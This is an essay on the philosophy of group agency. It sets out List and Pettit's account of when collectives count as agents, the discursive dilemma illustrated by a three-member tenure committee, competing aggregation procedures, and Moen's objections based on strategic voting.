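# Group agency as a test of which collectives count as agents

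## What it takes for a group to be an agent

Group agency is the capacity of some organised collectives to form beliefs and goals of their own and to act on them. People routinely speak as if many collectives had it, as when they say that a central bank expects inflation to fall, a party backs a candidate, or a state declares war. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Group-agent realists think that it sometimes is, and that nobody can explain certain behaviour without it. Eliminativists think that we should replace talk of group agents with talk of their members. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives an especially detailed realist account, and much of the later debate starts from it.

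The disagreement matters in practice because people often need to know which collectives make decisions of their own. A judge who fines a company assumes that the company itself acted, and that the fine is more than a tax on its current shareholders. A citizen with a grievance against a ministry has to work out whether the ministry or a single official decided against her. An AI system that acts on people's behalf will face the same problem. Some researchers want such systems to respect the boundaries of other agents, which requires knowing who those agents are.

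On a formal criterion, a collective counts as an agent if it holds the right official status, such as an entry in the companies register. The entry makes it a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Anyone can check the register for almost nothing, and two people who check will agree. But an entry shows only that somebody filed the forms. A company with no staff or business, only a nameplate on a door, would count, while a tenants' association with elected officers, a budget and a settled policy on rent would not if it had never registered, even though local landlords know its position. A functional criterion, such as List and Pettit's, instead counts a collective by how it works, whatever its legal form.

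### The definition

List and Pettit first explain what an agent is in general, then turn to groups. Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, considers this order their real advance but ultimately rejects their case. Earlier realists had mostly pointed to some judgment or responsibility that belonged to a group and to none of its members, and concluded that the group must be an agent. A sceptic could reply that this begs the question, because the doubt was whether a group can hold a judgment at all. Once both sides accept a definition of agency for individual people, they can argue about whether any group meets it.

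By List and Pettit's definition, an agent is a system with three features:

- It has *representational states*, which depict how things are around it.
- It has *motivational states*, which specify how it requires things to be.
- It has the capacity to process both kinds of state, and so to step in when its surroundings fail to match what a motivational state specifies.

An agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Philosophers call beliefs, judgments, goals, preferences and intentions *attitudes*. This definition of an agent has caused little dispute. Even Raimo Tuomela, who held a rival theory and reviewed *Group Agency* critically, called the criteria "rather uncontroversial". The criteria don't include having a brain or feelings, and List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, accepts that group agents arguably lack conscious experience.

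Pettit's standard example is a robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. In the version in *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023), receptors continually scan the table top. If a bottle tips over at the far end, the scan changes some state inside the robot, which now represents a bottle lying on its side there. That does not match the goal, so the robot rolls across, grips the bottle and lifts it. If the next object is a nearer, squatter cup, the robot needs different movements to achieve the same result, and it has to select them based on what it registers about the cup. This flexibility makes the robot an agent, even though it has only one goal. A sunflower also reliably produces a result, since it keeps facing the sun, but it responds only to changes in the sun's angle, and Pettit finds it implausible to call the plant an agent.

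People can take the place of the receptors and levers. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, imagines the library team of a philosophy department. If someone leaves one of its books on a table, the team returns it to the right shelf, and it does the same if a different book is left somewhere else. It doesn't matter which member carries the book. The team has the goal of keeping the books in order, keeps track of where they are, and acts when one is out of place.

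In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts firms, collegial courts, universities, churches, non-governmental organisations and whole states as group agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even if they share intentions in the way that theorists of shared intention describe, because List thinks the individuals remain the agents in these cases. Kang cautions that the 2011 book argues only that group agents are possible and leaves open which actual groups are agents, which has to be settled case by case.

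### Three standards of rationality

A system might handle its beliefs and goals so badly that there is no point in calling them beliefs and goals. List and Pettit therefore require "a modicum of rationality". In a review of their book, Champagne (2014) describes the three relations they use to measure rationality.

Under the *attitude-to-fact* standard, beliefs should fit the evidence. A shipping firm, for example, should stop believing a port is open when its captains report that it is closed.

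The attitude-to-action requirement is that a group's conduct should follow from its beliefs and goals. If a charity has decided to leave a country and knows that its lease there ends in June, it should not renew the lease.

The *attitude-to-attitude* standard is that beliefs and goals should fit with each other. A town council fails this standard if it plans a bridge, believes the bridge needs a tax rise, and rules out any tax rise.

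Agents often fall short of these standards. In bad light, Pettit's robot may misjudge where the bottle is, a failure of attitude to fact, and it may knock a glass off the table while trying to right it, a failure of attitude to action. Pettit accepts both failures as long as the robot does well under normal conditions, and the same applies to groups. Groups have a particular difficulty in fitting their attitudes to each other, because majority votes by consistent people can be jointly inconsistent (the discursive dilemma). In List and Pettit's terms, a group that notices such an inconsistency and votes again is reasoning as well as behaving rationally, because it now has attitudes about its own attitudes and uses them to correct mistakes.

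Champagne doubts that agents need to care much about truth. Religious groups, he says, often hold together and last precisely because they disregard evidence. He has a point, but it is more limited than he suggests. A church whose creed is immune to evidence still has to know what the roof repairs will cost and which parishes lack a priest. If it routinely got such things wrong, it could not pursue any purpose, including survival. The standard has to apply to the beliefs that guide a group's actions, but it can be looser for the rest.

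### Robustness, puppets and look-up tables

One success proves little, since it might be luck. An observer wants to know whether the pattern would hold if circumstances were different, and they can differ in two ways.

An agent has *situational robustness* if it would go on pursuing its goals sensibly in a range of situations, including ones that never arise. For example, an airline's plans and procedures indicate, at least roughly, what it would do if the price of fuel doubled. Pettit borrows a word from decision theory and says that a corporation has a *kinematics*, a settled basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances change.

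A group agent can also persist when its parts change, which is called *internal robustness*. The airline still flies its routes and services its debts after half its board retires, a hangar burns down, and a third of its pilots leave for a competitor. Internal robustness explains why turnover does not end a company's responsibility for its past conduct. List gives the example of the oil company Exxon, which intuitively remains responsible for the conduct that critics hold against it, even though managers and employees have come and gone since.

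Puppets are a good test of whether robustness matters. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain. A computer on Mars works out its every movement and controls its nerves by radio, and the body behaves just like an ordinary person. Most people would say that the body is not an agent. It has no states of its own that register the situation and shape what it does next, and the pattern in its behavior lasts only as long as the computer maintains it. A committee that approves whatever an outside patron sends it is the group equivalent. Some critics suspect that all corporations are like this. List discusses a reply by the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that corporations respond to reasons through their own mechanisms and so are not puppets. That seems right as a general answer, though particular companies could still be puppets.

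A group that follows a look-up table fails differently. A night crew at a chemical plant might have a binder that lists which lever to pull for every warning light, though none of them knows what the plant makes. As long as the lights are in the binder, the crew does as well as a group that understood its job. When a light comes on that isn't in the binder, the crew has no basis for choosing a lever. A subtler defect is that the binder's entries are independent, so if a valve jams, somebody has to rewrite each affected line. An agent's attitudes form what Pettit calls an "interconnected, relatively holistic web", so the single new belief that a valve has jammed changes what it would do in dozens of situations at once.

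Both examples become awkward for the test if the operator on Mars never tires and the binder covers every possible situation. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine like the binder, with a stored reply for any conversation. In these limiting cases, outward behaviour would match an agent's in all circumstances, and only somebody who looked inside could tell the difference. People who endorse the test disagree about whether it includes looking inside, which determines whether it excludes these cases.

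### Giving one's word

Pettit also puts great weight on a group's ability to talk. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent: how it deals with its impersonal environment, and how it deals with other agents. Either kind may be enough to show that a person is an agent, but he holds that only the interpersonal kind can establish a group's agency in practice. That evidence is *conversability*, which means that spokespersons speak for the group with one voice and the members live up to what the spokespersons say.

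Some promises are hard to make sense of without treating a group as a party to them. Suppose somebody at a library's desk says, "The library will replace your copy by Friday." The speaker is making this promise on the library's behalf. If the speaker resigns on Thursday, a colleague still has to produce the book, and if nobody does, the complaint goes to the library. A group's physical actions are easier to explain without mentioning the group, because its members carry them all out. An observer who sees books return to the shelves can credit a few tidy individuals rather than a team.

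The argument for this idea depends on the difference between reporting an attitude and committing oneself to it. Suppose Anna tells a friend she intends to help him move house on Saturday, but then stays at home. If she was merely *reporting* her intention, as she might report somebody else's, she can say that she misread her own mind or that she has changed it since. Because these two excuses are so easy to make, she risked little by speaking. She could have risked more by *avowing* the intention, which means speaking in a way that gives up the first excuse, or by *pledging* it, which gives up both. A promise is a familiar kind of pledge.

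Pettit argues that the first excuse is never available to a group. He draws on Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century took up the medieval idea that many people could act as one body if someone had the authority to speak and act for them. In the simplest arrangement, the members of a company of merchants (one of Hobbes's own examples) accept a single spokesperson and undertake to act in the company's name as that person directs. When the spokesperson announces that the company wants a trading post in Smyrna, the announcement creates that wish, since the members will now act accordingly. The company had no earlier attitude for anyone to misread, so whatever it says about its attitudes has the force of an avowal.

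A group can also pledge. A firm that wants credit gains so much from being trusted that it has reason to stick to its stated intentions when it would otherwise reconsider them. Often it can commit itself without saying so. Where everybody expects companies to keep contracts and respect property, others take a company that does business and says nothing to the contrary to have committed itself to doing so. Pettit calls these commitments "virtual". With them in place, the group is a person in Hobbes's sense, something that presents itself to others and invites them to rely on it. Contract and property law formalize many of these dealings, but such dealings also take place outside the law.

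Where a group runs on one person's word, Pettit concedes that it may be more accurate to speak of a dictator with many hands than of a group agent. Most groups instead construct a voice out of votes, committees and procedures. Either way, Pettit requires the members to go along with that voice intentionally, in the weak sense that they foresee that they are contributing to the group's performance. They need not do so gladly or even by choice. A worker who took the job because the alternative was starvation still plays a part. The 2011 book was laxer. One passage allows that people may contribute to a group agent without knowing that it exists, and Champagne objects that claims about such agents would be nearly impossible to falsify. Pettit's later requirement seems better.

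Conversability cannot be part of the definition of agency, because the robot does not talk. Nor do ant colonies and beehives, which Pettit is willing to call group agents of another sort, run by routines over which the insects have no discretion. Even for human groups, he writes in *Five elements of group agency*, a capacity for commitment is strictly speaking an extra. It inevitably develops once a group pursues its goals flexibly, through members who acquiesce in a voice that they have authorised or built, so others can recognise a group agent by it. The thesis that no other evidence will do is plausible, though rather less surprising, if evidence of conversability is understood generously. It would seem too strong if it required talk with outsiders, since a clandestine organisation might plan, adapt and replace its losses without ever saying a word to them. But Pettit accepts indirect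 as well as direct evidence of interpersonal dealings, and intercepted orders from such an organisation to its own members could presumably count.

A group's public statements can also misrepresent its beliefs. List quotes a newspaper report that Exxon made very accurate climate predictions in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades publicly disparaging that science. A spokesperson has the authority to settle what a group believes because the members follow the spokesperson when they act for the group. A press statement that nobody inside the company acts on lacks that authority. Otherwise, Exxon would have believed its own denials, and no company could ever lie. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to compare what a group says with what its members then do.

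### Functionalism and interpretivism

"It functions as an agent" can mean two things, because a criterion can be functional in the broad sense that it tests how a collective works without being *functionalist* in the narrower sense that philosophers of mind use.

Functionalists hold that a group has a belief if and only if it has a state that plays the causal role of that belief. For the belief that it is raining, the role is roughly that there is some state *x* such that evidence of rain brings *x* about, and *x*, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella. Functionalists then define the wish in the same way, and continue until no mental terms remain. The formula doesn't restrict what *x* consists of, so *x* could be a pattern of firing neurons or an entry in a company's planning documents that prompts the purchasing department to act. Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein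 defend accounts of group agency along these lines.

Interpretivists judge agency by behaviour. Deborah Tollefsen, the main defender of the view for groups, holds that something is an agent if others can make sense of it by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. More exactly, a group has a belief if and only if an ideal observer who knew everything about the group's outward behaviour would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing the belief. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of looking at a system the *intentional stance*.

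Scholars disagree about whether List and Pettit are interpretivists or functionalists. Strohmaier classes them as interpretivists because they say that a system's "performance itself should dictate" which attitudes others ascribe to it. He notes that Tollefsen reads them as functionalists, and he thinks they invited this misreading by writing at such length about the internal procedures of groups. Pauer-Studer (2014) also describes their account as functionalist. List and Pettit have called themselves functionalists, apparently in a sense loose enough to cover both views. In 2023 List declared himself "fully realist". He holds that being interpretable as an agent is good evidence of being one, but that further facts could overturn this evidence and that interpretability does not define what an agent is. This is hard to reconcile with Strohmaier's classification, but List said it after Strohmaier's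 article appeared and was speaking only for himself.

Functionalists can immediately rule out limiting cases such as the Martian puppet and the all-inclusive binder, because nothing in them plays the role of a belief. Interpretivists need another reason to exclude them, and they risk counting far too many groups as agents. For example, an observer could predict a good deal about humanity by ascribing to it the intention to warm the planet. Strohmaier, who gives this example, thinks List and Pettit can exclude it with their standards of rationality, because humanity also closes coal plants and so does not behave as that intention would require. Tollefsen requires an agent to produce speech that others can interpret, which humanity as a whole does not do. Her requirement is close to Pettit's conversability.

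Strohmaier's case against interpretivism rests on an example. A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing five names from an urn, and by chance the same five people end up on the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. One day an unsigned email invites everybody to the pub. The members know which committee sent it because they remember at which meeting they decided on it, but the outward behaviour of the two committees is identical. An interpretivist can reply that the right committee would say it sent the email if somebody asked. To block that reply, Strohmaier supposes that each committee can end itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint session, the members flip a coin to settle whether each committee intends to end itself or each intends to end the other, and both immediately cease to exist, so neither can be asked. The five people can still say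 which way the coin fell, so there is a fact about what each committee intended that outward behaviour could never reveal.

Counting the discussion at the meeting as the committees' behaviour, as an interpretivist might want to, erases the difference between the two theories. A person's skull roughly separates inner workings from behaviour, but a group has no such physical boundary. Strohmaier proposes instead that a member's action is outward behaviour of the group only if it engages with something outside the group. For example, shelving a book counts, but arguing with another member about where it goes does not.

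The example is contrived, but it is persuasive about which attitudes a group has. It bears less on which groups are agents, since both theories can count both committees as agents. It also fits investigators' practice of asking for the minutes when an organisation's conduct is ambiguous.

Champagne, by contrast, objects that List and Pettit count too few groups as agents. He argues that the intentional stance can be applied to anything, and that people usefully talk about what Generation X values, yet List and Pettit exclude such loose collections and reserve agency for bodies that resemble commercial corporations. He adds that ascribing a belief is more obviously something the observer does than a fact about the group. List answers the second point by arguing that it is reasonable to accept provisionally whatever the best explanations need, as physicists accept electromagnetic fields. If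 social scientists cannot explain how certain collectives behave without treating them as agents, then it is reasonable to accept that those collectives are agents. Economists model firms as agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states.

The same argument applies to Generation X. "Generation X values independence" is useful shorthand, but we can replace it with "most people born in those years value independence" without losing any meaning. If we could replace every statement about a firm or a court with one about what most of its members think, the eliminativists would be right about those groups too. The realist therefore needs cases where the replacement fails because the group holds a view that most of its members do not.

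## A tenure committee of three: how a group comes to hold views its members reject

Even a group of three people can hold a view that most of them reject. Suppose a university gives junior academics tenure, a permanent post, if and only if they are good at both research and teaching. A committee has to apply the rule to one candidate and give reasons for its decision. Its members, Ada, Ben and Carla, all accept the rule but disagree about the candidate. Ada thinks the candidate is good at both. Ben thinks her research is good but her teaching is poor, and Carla thinks the opposite.

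| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers fit the rule, but the majority's do not. The committee votes two to one that the candidate is a good researcher, two to one that she is a good teacher, and two to one against giving her tenure. Ada and Ben consider her a good researcher, while Ada and Carla consider her a good teacher. Only Ada believes she is both, so only Ada supports tenure. Moen (2021) works through this case in *Eliminating Group Agency* to reject group-agent realism, but the same votes also illustrate the realists' main argument.

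The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the pattern in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, a majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, and a majority that he is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem has little to do with law. In one of their examples, three workers who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, but nobody supports the sacrifice.

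The questions can come up at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, vote in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Different majorities could support the tax cut, support the defence increase, and reject any other cuts. Any group that keeps a record of its decisions and expects to stand by them runs this risk.

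### Why no even-handed procedure always works

An obvious response is to look for a better aggregation procedure, a rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions, which appear here as they later grouped them in *Group Agency*:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for any judgments the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent and answers every question.
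- *Collective rationality*: the group also answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
- *Anonymity*: every member's judgments have equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

Majority voting on every question meets all of these conditions except collective rationality. The theorem applies to groups of two or more that must judge at least two separate matters and also whether both hold, as the tenure committee does.

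The committee's own case shows how the proof works. Three statements each have exactly two supporters: the candidate is a good researcher, she is a good teacher, and she should not get tenure. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two members support a statement, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which statement they support, so the committee must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it breaks its own rule, which gives tenure to anyone good at both research and teaching and to no one else. If it accepts none, it must hold that she is a bad researcher and a bad teacher and should get tenure, because it has to answer every question. That also breaks the rule.

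The argument doesn't depend on majorities, so it also rules out two-thirds voting and even a rule that the minority wins. It extends to larger odd-numbered committees if we add members in pairs, one who accepts all three statements and one who rejects all three, because each pair adds one supporter to each statement. In an even-numbered committee, an even split on tenure is enough for the argument, since the committee would have to accept both tenure and its denial or accept neither.

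The conditions clash because anonymity and systematicity together let the procedure use only the number of votes for each statement taken alone, while consistency depends on how the answers fit together. Ada, Ben and Carla each gave consistent answers, but counting the votes on each statement separately does not preserve that consistency.

### What each way out costs

A group that gives up universal domain relies on its members not to disagree in ways that make the group's views inconsistent. List and Pettit describe one pattern of opinion that avoids this problem. If the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no, then majority voting gives consistent results for any odd number of members. The person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group adopts that person's views. Ada, Ben and Carla cannot form such a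 line, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the two ends. If Carla came to think that the candidate's teaching was also poor, they could stand in the order Ada, Ben, Carla, and the committee would agree with Ben on every question. Discussion might lead members to opinions that fit this pattern, but in *Group Agency* List and Pettit see no good reason to expect it, even in a fairly like-minded panel of experts.

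Giving up anonymity is easier to arrange. The committee could let Ada decide, and its judgments would be as consistent as hers. In a milder version, a chair decides only when the votes clash, and members who object can appeal. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this kind of authority, and shareholders can revolt against it. They later object to giving up anonymity, partly on democratic grounds and partly because the group can lose knowledge. If Ben is the only member who has sat in on the candidate's lectures, a committee that defers to Ada loses what he learned there. Also, if one person settles everything, the group's views are just that person's.

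The committee could instead relax collective rationality by leaving some questions open. A group voting on *k* questions can avoid contradictions by accepting an answer only when more than (*k*−1)/*k* of its members support it, which for three questions means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from any one accepted answer, so even if the dissenters on each question are different people, together they can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore agrees with every answer the group accepts, and since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too.

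In a committee of three, however, a threshold of more than two thirds requires unanimity. Ada, Ben and Carla agree only on the rule, so the committee would have no opinion about the candidate. A larger group can accept the premises without reaching the conclusion. Suppose that 70 members out of 100 think she is a good researcher, 70 think she is a good teacher, and only 40 think she is both. The group accepts that she is good at research and good at teaching, but 40 votes are too few to give her tenure and 60 are too few to deny it. The group could conclude that she should get tenure, since this follows from what it has accepted. But it would then accept a statement with 40 supporters after refusing one with 60, and so give up systematicity as well. List and Pettit think that few groups could get anything done under such a threshold. They find it even less attractive to let a group contradict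 itself or ignore what follows from its own judgments, since it could hardly act on the result.

They prefer to relax systematicity. The group treats some questions as prior, votes on those, and works out the rest from the answers. The group has to choose which questions are prior, because logic alone doesn't determine this. The university's rule makes research and teaching look like the natural premises, but a member who feels sure that the candidate does not deserve a permanent post may reason in the other direction and conclude that something must be wrong with her research or teaching.

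### The same votes under four procedures

The choice matters to the candidate because procedures that relax systematicity can give different results from identical votes.

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the committee votes on research and on teaching and derives its answer about tenure from the results. Both votes pass two to one, so the candidate gets tenure, although two of the three members oppose it.

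Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee votes directly on tenure, and she loses by two to one. To be consistent, the committee must then deny that she is good at both research and teaching, but the vote does not determine which she is bad at. The committee needs a further rule before it can tell her why it turned her down.

Under the *distance-based procedure*, the committee adopts the consistent set of answers closest to its members' answers overall, counting one point for each answer on which a member differs. Ada's answers score four, because Ben and Carla each disagree with two of them. Ben's and Carla's answers also score four, and answering no to everything scores five, so the result is a three-way tie. Moen takes this procedure to accept the conclusion on an equivalent set of votes, but it does so only if the tie is broken in favor of accepting it.

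A larger committee shows what is distinctive about measuring distance. Suppose two of seven members share Ada's views, three share Ben's and two share Carla's. Majorities still think the candidate is a good researcher (five to two) and a good teacher (four to three). Ben's answers now have the smallest total distance, at eight, against ten each for Ada's and Carla's. The committee therefore adopts Ben's answers, praising the candidate's research but overruling the majority on her teaching and denying her tenure.

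Pettit favours a more flexible procedure that starts with a *straw vote*. The members vote provisionally, discuss any conflicts between the majority views, and vote again. Ben and Carla might persuade Ada that she has overrated the teaching, or they might decide that a committee that has praised both halves of the candidate's work cannot reasonably refuse her tenure. Tollefsen says that members in such discussions take up the organisation's point of view in place of their own.

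| Procedure | Research and teaching | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Good at both | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | Not good at both, with the fault left open | No |
| Distance-based | Tie between good at both, good at research only, and good at teaching only | Depends on the tie-break |
| Straw vote | Depends on the discussion | Depends on the discussion |

A university can get an even stranger result by dividing the work. Suppose one panel judges research and another judges teaching. Everyone on the research panel thinks the candidate is a good researcher and a bad teacher, and everyone on the teaching panel thinks the reverse. All of them would refuse her tenure. But each panel reports only on its own subject, so both reports are favourable and the university grants her tenure. Moen uses an abstract version of this arrangement, which he considers rare, in *Redundant Group Agency*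 (2019).

### Holism, and the case against Hobbes

List and Pettit hold that a group consists of nothing but its members, organised in a certain way. If we know what every member thinks about every question and which procedure the group uses, we can work out what the group thinks. Philosophers call this dependence *supervenience*, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless its members' attitudes or its way of combining them also differ.

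The dependence is *holistic*, however. The group's view on one question depends on the members' views on all the connected questions, so it cannot be traced to their views on that question alone. Suppose that in a second committee, one member thinks the candidate good at both parts of the job and two think her good at neither. In both this committee and Ada's, one member favours tenure and two oppose it. Yet under the premise-based procedure, Ada's committee grants tenure and the other refuses it. Somebody who knew only what the members thought about tenure could not predict either decision.

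Realists think this explains why we need to ascribe attitudes to groups themselves. Two committees whose members think exactly alike can reach opposite decisions because one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. Tollefsen concludes that social scientists must accept explanations that appeal to what groups believe and intend. But Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that the step from the theorem to irreducible agency relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes may determine a group's intentions.

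Pettit also uses the dilemma against Hobbes, from whom he took the idea of a group that speaks through an authorised representative. Hobbes called such a group an agent only "by fiction", with no mind or voice apart from its representative's. If the representative was an assembly, the voice of the majority counted as the voice of all. Pettit objects that the majority may not have a coherent voice. A representative who reported every majority vote of Ada's committee would announce that the candidate met both requirements for tenure but should not get it. To speak coherently, the committee has to depart from the majority on at least one question, so its views are no longer just what most of its members think.

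The same argument counts against the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. His view fits many statements about public opinion, but not the workers who buy the electrocution guard under a premise-based procedure, because nobody in the company thinks the sacrifice worthwhile.

A more cautious kind of fictionalist, common among scholars of international relations, models states as agents to help predict what they do, without believing that they are agents. Pettit replies that if a group reliably behaves as an agent would, its agency is not fictional. The inconsistency of majorities gives this reply little support. The reply depends on the functional criterion being right, and a fictionalist who thinks agency requires more than reliable behaviour can still reject it.

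### Members who vote strategically

Moen accepts the theorem and agrees that it refutes the simple version of Hobbes's view. He objects to the assumption that members answer each question honestly. If they don't, there may be no contradiction for the procedure to resolve, and the decision may depend on what the members want rather than on how the group combines their judgments.

Suppose Ben and Carla care far more about keeping the candidate out than about the reasons the committee gives. In Moen's terms, they have *outcome-oriented* preferences. They know how the votes stand and that the committee uses the premise-based procedure, so they can tell that honest votes will give her tenure. Ben therefore votes against her research, which he admires, and Carla votes against her teaching. The committee finds by two to one that she is bad at both, and denies her tenure. She would also have been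 denied tenure under the conclusion-based procedure, even if Ben and Carla had voted honestly. According to Moen, the distance-based procedure gives the same result too, because the false votes make the majorities consistent and leave no distance to minimise.

Suppose instead that the members have *reason-oriented* preferences and care most about the premises. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote honestly and the candidate gets tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Moen expects Ben and Carla to vote for tenure against their own judgment, so that the committee endorses the strengths they see in her. The other procedures again give the same result. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the outcome whichever procedure the committee uses, so a realist who credits the decision to the committee's way of reasoning overlooks those preferences.

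The half of the argument about outcomes is convincing, and it requires only one member to lie. If Ben votes against the research, that premise fails even if Carla votes honestly. The half about reasons is weaker. Ben believes that the candidate's research is good and her teaching is bad. If he wants the committee to be right about both, voting for tenure defeats his purpose, because it commits the committee to praising her teaching. Moen's result requires Ben to care about the research and hardly at all about the teaching, but caring about reasons doesn't imply that.

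The procedure can also affect what the committee believes, even when it no longer affects who gets tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee turns the candidate down without saying which part of her work is at fault. Under the premise-based procedure with Ben as the only liar, the committee records that she is a bad researcher and a good teacher. She may then spend three years improving the wrong thing, and a later committee that reads the file may rely on the finding.

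Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that somebody has to set the agenda. If Ben sets it and calls a vote only on tenure, the candidate loses. If he calls votes on research and teaching and lets the committee derive the rest, she wins. Moen argues that we can understand either result as Ben's work, without a group mind. He appeals to a principle of parsimony, which List and Pettit share, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the beliefs and aims of Ada, Ben and Carla explain everything the committee does, we don't need to ascribe beliefs to the committee as well. Moen allows that speaking of the committee's beliefs may still be a useful fiction.

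List and Pettit often compare explaining a group's conduct to explaining a person's. We don't explain why somebody took an umbrella by describing individual neurons, and on their account we shouldn't explain a group's conduct by describing individual members. Moen replies that neurons have no aims of their own and don't try to anticipate each other, whereas committee members have aims and do try to anticipate each other. This difference is real and shows why a group's individual members are often worth examining, but it doesn't follow that the group as a whole never is.

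The point about agendas also applies less widely than Moen suggests. Ben can control the result only if he may choose the questions, and a university normally fixes them before it appoints the committee. Somebody must have written those rules, which leads to a related puzzle for Pettit. He holds that individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason together, and Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a collection of people could take that step unless it was already an agent. In the case of a tenure committee, other people set it up, and each new member goes along with the rules she finds there.

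### The party that denied global warming

When Ben and Carla vote strategically, the committee's judgments are consistent, and at least one member sincerely believes each of them. Moen thinks strategic voting can also produce group beliefs so detached from the evidence that the group stops looking like an agent. He imagines a three-member political party that uses the premise-based procedure to decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The members agree that the party should support cuts if emissions cause global warming and cuts will neither harm the economy nor intolerably restrict individual liberty.

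| | Emissions cause warming | No harm to the economy | No intolerable loss of liberty | Support cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes, but votes No | No | Yes, but votes No | No |
| Member C | Yes, but votes No | Yes, but votes No | No | No |
| Party's judgment | No | No | No | No |

Honest votes would pass all three premises and commit the party to cuts that B and C oppose. B and C therefore vote against all three, and the party denies that emissions cause warming, though every member believes that they do. If B and C knew each other's views, B could defeat the policy just by voting against the premise about liberty, which C already rejects. But Moen supposes that they are unsure how others will vote, so they also vote against the scientific premise for extra protection.

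The party's denial violates List and Pettit's attitude-to-fact standard. Dennett, whose intentional stance Moen uses as the test, allows for mistakes if something in the agent's situation explains them, such as evidence that is misleading or hard to get. Moen argues that nothing like this explains the party's mistake. The evidence is plain, and all the members, whom List and Pettit call the group's "eyes and ears", have taken it in. To understand what went wrong, an observer has to stop treating the party as an agent and look at B and C.

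The example is weaker than it first appears. Individual people also deny evidence that would oblige them to do something they dislike, and we have no trouble understanding them. Moen considers this reply using the case of Linda, who rejects climate science because she wants to go on consuming as before. He answers that Linda does not contain smaller agents who lie to her for their own purposes. That is surely true, but the test was whether an observer can make sense of the behaviour. An observer can predict much of what the party does by assuming that it denies whatever would commit it to cutting emissions, and a similar assumption works for Linda. The denial has different internal causes in the two cases, but an interpretivist is not entitled to give that difference much weight.

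The party may also not believe what it voted for. If its treasurer keeps insuring the seaside offices against rising water and no one objects, the vote does not express the party's belief, just as Exxon's public denials did not express Exxon's. If the party instead cancels its flood insurance and tells its councillors to oppose sea walls, it has a false belief and will suffer for it. Either way, one bad belief does not end its agency. But if members lied about most questions the party voted on, its judgments would no longer track the facts, and it could not pursue its goals. Moen has found a way for a group to lose its agency, and the risk depends on how often members have reason to lie and do so.

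### Can a group make honesty pay?

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit address strategic voting by looking for arrangements that make honesty *incentive-compatible*, so that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her judgments. Franz Dietrich and List proved that, for connected questions, any rational procedure that works for all possible judgments and responds sensibly to votes is open to manipulation unless it makes one member a dictator. Such a procedure may still be safe if members don't want to manipulate it.

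One remedy is to choose a procedure that suits the members' existing aims. A direct vote on tenure gives nobody a reason to lie if everybody on the committee cares only about who gets tenure, and the premise-based procedure is similarly safe if everybody cares about the reasons. Moen replies that this secures honest votes but doesn't help the realist, since the members' aims still determine the outcome. The remedy also depends on members sharing the same concerns. When they don't, the only procedures that remain strategy-proof for every mixture of concerns either give one person all the power or can overrule a unanimous group.

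Alternatively, a committee might change what its members care about. It might persuade Ben to care more about reasons than about the result or, better for the realist, to answer every question truthfully for its own sake. If he did, the choice of procedure would again determine whether the candidate gets tenure. List and Pettit suggest that a group could encourage this through an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of manipulation, but they admit they find it hard to see how to create one. Moen points out that it would work only if members knew each other's true opinions, wanted each other's approval, and gave it for honesty. In the party, the people who would have to express disapproval are the two who lied.

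A tenure committee has better prospects of honest voting, because its members have usually read the same articles and student evaluations, and Ben can't call good research bad without some risk to his reputation. He may also simply dislike lying. Moen's argument works only if Ben would rather lie than see the candidate promoted. In larger groups, a single false vote rarely changes the result, so even a mild distaste for lying may be enough to keep people honest. Committees in which nobody ever votes strategically are probably rare, and hopefully committees in which everybody lies whenever it helps are rare too. Between these extremes the procedure makes some difference, but how much is an empirical question that game theory can't settle.

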